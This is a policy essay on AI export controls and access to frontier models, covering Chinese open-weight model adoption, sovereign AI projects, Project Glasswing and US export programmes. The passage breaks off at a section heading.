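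Economists would ordinarily expect an early lead in a technology to erode, but researchers at RAND raise the possibility that the leader in artificial general intelligence could entrench its position permanently. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes the more ordinary view that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. That is probably right if AI progress continues at roughly its present pace, but it could be wrong if AI begins to improve itself rapidly during the delay. The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position if rapid self-improvement began in the 2030s, when China might have its own chips. A five-year delay could therefore have a permanent effect or almost none, depending on whether rapid self-improvement begins in that time.

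This matters less for countries that aren't trying to build frontier models. Britain or Kenya can benefit from a research race without winning it, if the winner sells the results.

### Is everyone still better off?

One reply is that absolute capability matters, not relative position. The world's AI compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so even if China's share halved in a year, it would have 65 per cent more compute than before. Training costs are also falling, so abilities available only at the frontier today should be cheap within a few years.

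This reply is stronger for medicine than for security or trade. An accounting firm in Manila may have better AI every year and still lose its foreign customers to American firms with even better AI. Bargaining power is also relative, so a country could grow richer while having less say over the terms on which it gets the next model.

The reply also compares the present with the past, when the relevant comparison is with the present as it would be without the control. A patient who would have had a treatment in 2027 and gets it in 2028 has lost a year, even if both years are better than 2026. To show that a control leaves people better off, its defenders have to show that it prevents harms at least as large as the delay causes. (Whether an unequal distribution would be unfair even if everyone gained is a separate question.)

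### What evidence would settle it?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the controls. Epoch's figures describe where chips went, and Rhodium's scenarios depend on assumptions about policy and production. Lehdonvirta and colleagues leave it to later researchers to find out how far government policies explain a country's position. The most direct evidence is still Moonshot's reported forecast of how much slower it would be without rented chips, which is one company's estimate.

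The Diffusion Rule would have made a good test if it had not been withdrawn early. It put Spain in its top tier and Poland in its middle one, though each had two cloud regions and no AI chips in the 2023 census. Researchers could have watched whether the two countries diverged once Poland's chip imports were capped.

The November 2026 rule offers another way to test whether the controls widen the gap. Brazil now needs licences for advanced chips and Mexico generally doesn't, and both had only V100s in 2023. If the two had been importing chips at similar rates before November and Brazil then fell behind, the rule would be the most likely cause. A tax change or electricity shortage in one country could also explain the difference, so researchers would need to compare several such pairs. Malaysia would be harder to interpret because BIS chose it partly for its recent trade in chips, and any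 imports that stopped might have been bound for China rather than for use in Malaysia.

Such a study would need monthly chip deliveries by country, the nationality of the chips' owners and main renters, and BIS's records of how many licence applications it refused and how long it took to decide the rest. Even the basic totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question in its title as unanswered. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

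Cloud companies know how many chips they have in each country but treat the numbers as highly confidential, and none of the experts in the Compute North study would disclose them. Governments could require companies to report them. Norway already makes data centre operators register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

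## Do countries that are shut out find other suppliers?

Critics of restriction often argue that it defeats its own purpose, because excluded countries will buy from China or build their own AI. RUSI made a version of this argument after the June directive, warning that rationing American models might push other countries towards models they can download, which would be an opportunity for China.

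Countries that are shut out can replace American AI models much more easily than American chips. They can choose from hundreds of other models, many of them Chinese, but they have almost nowhere else to buy chips in quantity, because China can't make enough for its own developers.

### How far Chinese models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

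Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a bank that runs a model for thousands of staff might download it only once. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), whereas the largest open models have a hundred times that many.

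Other measures also suggest that Chinese models are widely used, though. In February 2026, 70 per cent of the new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in research papers that used a single family of models.

### Where the 61 per cent figure comes from

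The widely repeated statistic that Chinese models went from under 2 per cent to about 61 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter compares two numbers that measure different things. OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies.

The first probably comes from Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, who found that Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 per cent of the platform's tokens in one week of late 2024. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) The second describes a single week in February 2026, which Gülen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion tokens that week, out of 8.7 trillion for the ten most popular models. But the whole platform processed about 12.1 trillion:

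5.3 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 61 per cent of the top ten's tokens

5.3 ÷ 12.1 ≈ 44 per cent of all tokens

Chinese models' real share of tokens was probably a little above 44 per cent, since some of them would have ranked outside the top ten. Nearly half of the Chinese tokens went to one model, MiniMax M2.5, which two coding tools had just been offering for free.

Counting only the most popular models would be even more misleading now. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the top nine models in the week ending 22 November were Chinese. These six processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. The six Chinese models therefore had 85 per cent of the top nine's traffic, but only about 53 per cent of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. Even so, the Chinese share of the platform's traffic has grown from almost nothing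 to more than half in two years.

Even the corrected figure covers only OpenRouter. Yicai Global points out that it leaves out consumer apps, models that organisations run on their own machines, and requests sent directly to developers or through cloud companies. It may also miss much of the use in poorer countries, since more than 80 per cent of the tokens in Aubakirova and colleagues' sample were in English.

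Counting tokens also gives heavy weight to AI agents, which reread their own work at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts agents at 79 per cent of tokens in November but only 21 per cent of requests. Open-weight models from all countries handled 73 to 78 per cent of tokens that month, yet closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Customers therefore paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models, presumably because they found them better for some work.

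### Did exclusion cause the switch?

Much of the switch to Chinese models came before the June 2026 directive, in which Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. Chinese models took the lead in downloads in the summer of 2025, after Washington had withdrawn the Diffusion Rule. On OpenRouter, they have been ahead every week since about the start of May 2026, six weeks before the directive.

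Many of the users are also American. Gülen quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". These firms chose Chinese models even though they have the best access to American ones.

Price is a better explanation. *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a composite index of AI ability in January 2026. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

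Chip controls may have contributed less directly. Luong leaves open whether Chinese developers release their models openly as a strategy or out of necessity. A company that is short of chips can't easily serve millions of foreign customers, but it can publish a model for them to run on their own hardware. If that was part of the reason, the controls helped create competition for the American companies they were supposed to keep ahead. The Entity List doesn't prevent this. The Chinese developer Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, and in that November week one of its models was the third most popular on OpenRouter.

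Some people have lost access without any known government order. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that until September 2026, anyone in the Democratic Republic of Congo who opened Anthropic's Claude saw a message that it was unavailable in their region. The Congolese government then announced that Claude was available after "official outreach" to Anthropic, but neither side explained what had changed. Before the announcement, some Congolese users had kept using the American supplier through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

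### What African developers choose

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a fuller account of these choices in November. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) argues that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency, by which Munga means control over what they build. The article draws on individual projects and figures from Hugging Face, so it is more useful for understanding why a developer might pick a Chinese model than for estimating how many do so for each reason.

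Sunflower, a language model for Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, gives farmers weather information and advice in local languages. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, tested American and Chinese models and found that Alibaba's handled the country's dozens of languages better than Meta's or Google's, according to Zhang (2026), in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* ("Chinese AI models find favour in the African market").

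But for newer work, the developer used Google's open-weight Gemma. Munga says Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, need less compute to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that developers are "choosing what China offers" rather than choosing China, and that a better American product could win them back.

Chinese models can be much cheaper to use than American ones. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese model to search about a million legal documents. Zhang reports that the system cost about $25,000 to develop and maintain, and that Simons thought a commercial American model such as Claude might have cost more than $1 million. That is one customer's estimate, but even if it is several times too high, most start-ups in Nairobi could not afford the American option. Funding is also part of the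 problem. *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI* (McLeod, 2026) reports that the investor Lexi Novitske links the use of Chinese models to a retreat of US private capital from Africa.

Access to AI models depends on hardware as well as permission. Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI company, told Xinhua that Kenya has few AI chips, so models that need less computing power are easier to run there (*Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization*, 2026). Most of his clients choose a Chinese model.

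Some developers told Zhang that, in terms of control, using an American model was like renting a house and using a Chinese one was like owning a home. The June shutdown made the comparison more persuasive. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) treats the shutdown as a reason for Africans to use downloaded models, which Washington can't switch off. ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa* describes start-ups building on open models partly to keep control of their data.

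Xinhua and Zhang's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, are Chinese state media and have an obvious interest in this story. But Munga, writing for an American think tank, describes much the same motives. A developer could have any of these motives without having been shut out of anything.

### How sovereign is sovereign AI?

Governments are more worried than developers about being cut off, and several want sovereign AI, meaning models or infrastructure that no foreign government can switch off. Around the time of the June directive, the European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package. RUSI reports that the package includes an open-source strategy with "EU-grown" AI tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to help Europe build the infrastructure for frontier AI.

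In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". (Thales UK belongs to a French group, so even the list of partners is not entirely British.)

These projects and their counterparts elsewhere control different things:

| Project | Under national or regional control | Still dependent on American companies |
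|---|---|---|
| EU: Mistral's models and the Jupiter supercomputer | Mistral's weights; Jupiter's data centre in Germany | Jupiter's 24,000 or so Nvidia processors |
| Britain: the planned sovereign model | The weights, if the project succeeds; public data centres such as Isambard-AI's in Bristol | Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia processors |
| Latin America: Latam-GPT | Regional training data and the adapted weights | Meta's Llama as the starting model; Amazon's cloud for the first version |
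| India: Sarvam | Indian-language data, weights and data centres | The 4,096 Nvidia H100s that the government allotted to it |
| United Arab Emirates: Falcon | The weights | Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, which trained Falcon 180B |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain and the ALLaM models | Arabic data, weights and data centres | Nvidia chips that need a US licence |

The sovereign AI projects all control their model weights or hope to, most control their data, and none has a domestic supply of advanced chips. *Sovereign AI* (Vota, 2026) points out that the most vocal advocate of sovereign AI is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips for it. A government that spends heavily to become independent of American models may end up buying more from Nvidia.

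Trading dependence on hosted models for dependence on chips isn't necessarily a bad bargain, because a chip cutoff takes effect much more slowly. Washington can end hosted access within hours, as it did in June. If it blocked chip sales to India, Sarvam could keep using the chips it had already installed for perhaps five years, though it would fall behind as others bought better ones. That would give India time to negotiate or wait for another president. India would still need American consent to keep up with the frontier, but its hospitals could keep running their software without it.

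Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, adapts existing models to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. This is cheaper than training a large model from scratch, and the programme still controls its data and adapted weights. It previously used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and RUSI notes that it is now building on Qwen, a Chinese model. Singapore still had access to American models when it turned to Qwen, so its choice is weak evidence that restrictions drive customers away, but it does show how easily a government can change suppliers when the weights are public.

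In a July 2026 brief, Stanford HAI recommends managing interdependence instead of pursuing full self-sufficiency. That seems right for most of these countries, since even the EU would need many years to replace Nvidia, TSMC and the American cloud companies.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

If Chinese models still trail by about seven months, they are roughly 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. That gap is for the best Chinese models, which many users can't run. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight of them. A server like that costs many times the budget of Simons' legal search tool. A developer without one can rent the model from a cloud company, which brings back some of the risk of losing access, although several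 companies usually offer the same open model. Otherwise the developer has to use a smaller model, further behind the frontier.

The gap may hardly matter for summarising documents, translating or answering farmers' questions. Michie told Xinhua that Chinese models now perform as well as American ones and sometimes better. Language coverage can matter more than general ability, as Mwebaze found in Uganda.

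Open models seem to be weaker substitutes in cybersecurity. RUSI notes that they have come close to the frontier on some tests, but that closed models are still better at reasoning about how to exploit flaws. Skill and tools can make up part of the difference. In late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Defenders in Warsaw could also do a lot with a downloaded model, but they might miss the hardest flaws, which the newest American models are most likely to find. Substitution therefore works best for the everyday uses that governments have the least reason to restrict.

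### A flatter hierarchy or a new dependence?

Downloadable models let more people use AI and reduce Washington's power to decide who may use it. A copy on a server in Nairobi keeps working whatever the US or Chinese government orders. By contrast, DeepSeek's hosted service sends users' data to a Chinese company, which can also cut off their access.

Users still depend on developers to publish new models. Stanford HAI warns that there is no guarantee the Chinese government will keep supporting open models, and it might also limit foreign access to new ones. If Chinese releases stopped, users could return to American suppliers by downloading their open-weight models, and nobody could take those copies back. Some of these models are already popular. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads they set as a target for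 models of that size.

Dependence on infrastructure is harder to escape than dependence on a model. Zhang describes a data centre at Konza, near Nairobi, that Huawei built with the help of a Chinese loan and that supplies computing services to the Kenyan government. Sunflower's developer could move from Qwen to Gemma for the next project, but replacing a data centre takes years and a lot of money. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, said African countries wanted to use both American and Chinese technology. Using both is probably their best protection, because a supplier has less power over customers who can switch to another.

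Using another country's model can also be a step towards building one. Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese developers initially worked from Meta's Llama, and that DeepSeek released R1 little more than two years after ChatGPT came out. China had a large technology industry, thousands of AI researchers and a supply of Nvidia chips, some of them bought before the controls tightened. Uganda can download better models than those developers started with, but it has a very small technology industry and very few AI researchers or advanced chips.

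## How do AI developers weigh security against wider access?

Governments set limits on who may use a model, but developers make most of the everyday decisions about access. Nearly all developers say they want both security and wide access. When they disagree, their positions tend to align with the products they sell.

### Chip buyers and chip sellers

The Diffusion Rule's caps on chip sales divided American companies in early 2025. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the rule "misguided". Microsoft, which builds data centres around the world, asked the Trump administration to drop the caps. Its president, Brad Smith, warned that the capped countries would turn to China.

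Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with foreign developers, wanted to keep the rule. In April 2025 it proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. But it wanted to reduce the number of chips that buyers in those countries could import without a licence, which would have tightened the limits on small companies in Poland and India.

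Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the export controls on China failed because they pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei and gave Chinese engineers a reason to catch up. He wants the whole world, including China, to build its AI on American hardware. Nvidia would profit from that, and programmers who learn its software tend to stay its customers.

The argument for selling AI chips abroad is much stronger for some countries than for others. A chip sold to a Polish bank adds to Poland's computing power at little risk to anyone. The case for selling to China depends on Huawei being able to replace what Nvidia doesn't sell, but Huawei's output is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's.

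To reassure European customers who worry about being cut off, Smith promised in April 2025 that Microsoft would contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise offers some protection, but a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving its order. The promise also covers only Microsoft's own operations. Glasswing partners could reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview through Microsoft's cloud, but an order addressed to Anthropic would still have cut them off.

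### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for restricting AI first and sharing it widely later. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

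Amodei has since kept to the main points. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that democracies must outpace autocracies and called for chip controls on China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In May, Anthropic warned in *2028* (2026) that there was only "a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei again proposed a coalition whose members would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries.

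The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), also called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a scheme in which outside assessors would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic would have to submit its own models for testing, so the proposal isn't simply a way to restrict its rivals.

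If AI gives whoever leads a decisive military advantage, most countries would probably prefer a group of democracies to have it. But they would be giving their support now in return for benefits later, and a leader has less reason to share once it is safely ahead. Since June, when close allies lost access to Fable 5 overnight, countries have had more reason to ask what would make the coalition keep its promise. Although Amodei writes of a coalition, in practice one member, the United States, has made the decisions.

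In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that presenting the problem so adversarially will lead to good outcomes. If China expects the coalition to use its lead against it, China has more reason to race or to steal the technology.

Anthropic would gain commercially from the coalition, because its Chinese competitors would be short of chips and it could sell to every member. It has also been less strict about whose money it takes. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September.

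OpenAI describes its foreign business in similar terms. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which it presented as a way to spread "democratic AI". Through the programme, it helps other governments build data centres and offers their citizens versions of ChatGPT, in coordination with the US government. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a wealthy, energy-rich country that is not a democracy.

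At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for an international coalition led by the United States. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, they wanted it to cover chip controls that exclude adversaries and "structured access" to advanced models. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) describes them as supporting "equitable access". Structured access is compatible with equitable access only if the people who structure it treat countries equitably.

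### Whom companies refuse to serve

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 per cent owned by firms based in China or other places where it doesn't sell its products. The rule applies wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said they might use distillation to advance their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

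That second reason is partly commercial, though Anthropic gave up some sales. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The company was then worth $183 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

OpenAI and Google, by contrast, supplied advanced AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both developers confirmed this to the Financial Times in July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies among the firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

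The sales were legal because the list does not prohibit them. But they let Chinese companies buy through Singapore what they couldn't buy at home, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. American developers say distillation is dangerous, and these customers are among those best able to do it. The sales came about a month after Washington cut off a British hospital from Fable 5, which suggests that access depended as much on which American company a customer approached as on how dangerous the customer was.

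Chinese developers that publish their models' weights give up the power to choose their customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing was more a cultural choice than a commercial one, that it helped attract talented people, and that keeping a model closed would not stop others from catching up for long. Alibaba has a more obvious commercial reason, since people who use its free models may rent its cloud to run them, but this reason, like Liang's, does not address misuse. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed.

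### Who was in Project Glasswing?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public and let selected organisations use it to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four makers of chips, devices or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom, Apple and Cisco), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organisations that maintained important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

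The security reason was substantial. Mythos Preview had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

All 11 named partners were American. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. These companies run much of the world's software, so Anthropic would have had good reason to choose most of them anyway. But the programme gave Anthropic's investors and potential customers an early look at its best model.

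Anthropic may also have kept the group small because it lacked the compute to serve more companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in the spring that the US government opposed expansion for that reason. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* put the planned total at about 120 organisations and said officials also had security concerns.

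On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), new partners had to meet the company's security requirements and have code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic refused to name the countries. The Australian publication IDM, citing the Financial Times, listed 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) named Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the new members.

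Twelve of those 14 countries, all but India and Switzerland, had been in the top tier of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. None of the 14 was in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic's criteria don't mention nationality, but they favour large software suppliers, which are mostly in rich countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack on its entire power grid would affect fewer people than a failure at most of the partners might.

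Kenya still benefits when a Glasswing partner repairs software that Kenyans use, such as Linux, because the repair is available to everyone. But the programme does much less for software used only in Kenya, such as a local bank's payment system, because people outside Kenya have little reason to check it.

### How governments got in

| Government | How it sought access | What it received |
|---|---|---|
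| Britain | Its AI Security Institute already tested Anthropic's models | The institute tested Mythos Preview in April, and officials negotiated access for British banks |
| Japan | Its finance minister raised the matter with the US treasury secretary | Mythos Preview for the government and some financial institutions by 2 June |
| EU | The Commission held several meetings with Anthropic and sent officials to San Francisco | An invitation for ENISA in June, which Anthropic withdrew after the US directive; Mythos 5 in September |
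| India | The government asked to join Glasswing | Indian organisations reportedly joined in June, but the government was still seeking Mythos 5 in July |

Britain had the advantage of experience in testing models. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* reports that Britain's institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic could learn from such a capable tester. In Schaefer (2026), *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law said the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity" by comparison.

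Japan's success owed more to diplomacy. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said that Tokyo and the US Treasury had agreed on Japan's participation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised access in about two weeks, and it took about three. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), Katayama called Anthropic a private company "at least in principle" but suggested that the US government was playing the leading role.

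The EU approached Anthropic first, but the company could not decide alone. Anthropic held that Washington had to approve any access for foreign governments, Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC. Quartz also cited a Bloomberg report that Washington had blocked some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to expand the programme. Amodei had told the Financial Times in April that the company was "excited" for the governments of all US allies to use the technology, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic's reluctance therefore explains only part of the delay, perhaps a small part.

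The June directive widened the gap between American and foreign partners. Cisco and Dragos, an American industrial security company, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, while ENISA lost its invitation. Downing Street asked for an exemption for Britain and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web (2026) reported. India's IT ministry began testing critical code with other companies' frontier models while it waited, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026).

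### OpenAI's offer to Europe

In May 2026, while Anthropic was still talking to the Commission, OpenAI offered European businesses, governments and the EU's AI Office access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for vetted defenders. It also offered security briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI for Countries, wrote to the Commission and began contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

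Osborne said that companies like OpenAI "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety" and that the best tools should be for Europe's "many defenders, not just the few". Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* said the offer was probably as much about competing with Anthropic as about diplomacy. That seems likely, but the tool is no less useful to a European power company as a result. Tech Brew called Mythos more powerful, while Katayama said GPT-5.5 reportedly had comparable capabilities, so it is unclear how much Europe was missing.

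OpenAI's and Anthropic's records differed again in September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release, whereas Mythos had taken five months from Anthropic's first announcement. This comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because Astra was on general release with limits on its strongest cybersecurity abilities, while Anthropic had never released any version of Mythos to the public. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, which already existed when the agency received Mythos 5.

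### From invitations to applications

Anthropic has since made access less dependent on invitations. In August it began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that this is safer than direct access because the user can't ask the model to write an attack. The company also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

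On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models to applicants in three tiers, under published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them:

- **Defense Access** is for security teams and individual researchers. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. They need evidence such as professional certificates, an accreditation or a record of finding flaws.
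- **Specialized Access** is for testing the most critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target date.

The rules don't rank countries, although applicants must still be somewhere Anthropic does business. An independent researcher in Warsaw can now apply with a passport and a paid subscription. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is also cheaper, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners were due to pay for the Preview.

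This is a large improvement on a secret list of countries, and it came only six months after the first announcement. But Washington still has a role in the top tier, where a foreign electric utility might most need quick access. Established American or British firms will also find it easier to provide the documents required for the middle tier than a new firm in Nairobi will.

### Who gets the head start?

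Staged release can reduce misuse by giving defenders time to make repairs. Anthropic expected other developers to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months of June 2026, so staged release could give defenders only a short time. It makes sense for them to focus on the most widely used software, since one repair can protect millions of people. Anthropic also found that partners were discovering flaws faster than anyone could check and repair them, which weakens the case for adding thousands of users at once.

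Limiting early access to a few organisations means someone has to choose them. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". A bank with early access can also advertise better security than a foreign competitor without it. Attackers can study each published repair for clues to the original flaw, so an organisation that is slow to install repairs may be in more danger for a while than if nobody had found the flaw. Poorer countries, with fewer security staff, are likely to have more such organisations.

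Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it intended to expand its "geographical reach much further". When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, but it also said the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It did not explain how it would choose between widening access and preserving that lead.

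Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how it decides which countries get access first. Anthropic has not named the organisations for which it sought US government approval and was refused. If a power company in Nairobi was missing from Glasswing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic never considered it or the US government turned it down.

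## How do governments weigh the trade-off?

The US government wants to keep the best chips and models from its rivals, and it also wants the rest of the world to use American AI. These aims conflict whenever a restriction meant for China also limits sales to a customer the US wants to win. Presidents Biden and Trump both pursued the two aims, but Biden's officials worried most about selling too much to the wrong buyers, so the Diffusion Rule capped sales to most countries. Trump's officials are more concerned that tight limits will leave those countries to China.

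In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said American leadership in AI depended on exporting it to allies. He wanted the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure to use "American technology, standards, and values". A country that runs its ministries and hospitals on American AI products pays American companies and has less reason to buy Chinese ones. But Washington can then cut that country off, and customers who notice this may buy less.

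In June 2026 the Commerce Department was promoting and restricting AI exports at the same time. While it was inviting American companies to propose AI packages for export, Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners. He lifted the order on 30 June, the day proposals were due.

### The American AI Exports Program

The programme supports groups of companies that together offer a "full stack" of AI: hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. The department received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was three times as many as officials had expected. Commerce official David Fogel called the competition "a race America has to win".

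On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. US diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The groups get faster export licence reviews, help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments, and priority for federal financing. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI.

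The software company Salesforce leads one of the groups and is offering its cloud, data management tools, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A foreign tax office could start using such agents fairly quickly but would learn little about building them. In a country that needs chip licences, a complete American package may also arrive sooner than chips for a local developer, because the package gets the faster review. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for support for a single deal without offering every layer. That could reduce the bias if the department supports sales to foreign developers.

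In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme might merely approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The choice of Salesforce is some evidence for this, since the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A better test will be whether the packages reach countries where American companies sell little today. Officials told IANS that they were short of staff for this kind of commercial diplomacy, and short-staffed embassies will probably concentrate on the largest customers.

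### Pax Silica and its promise of access

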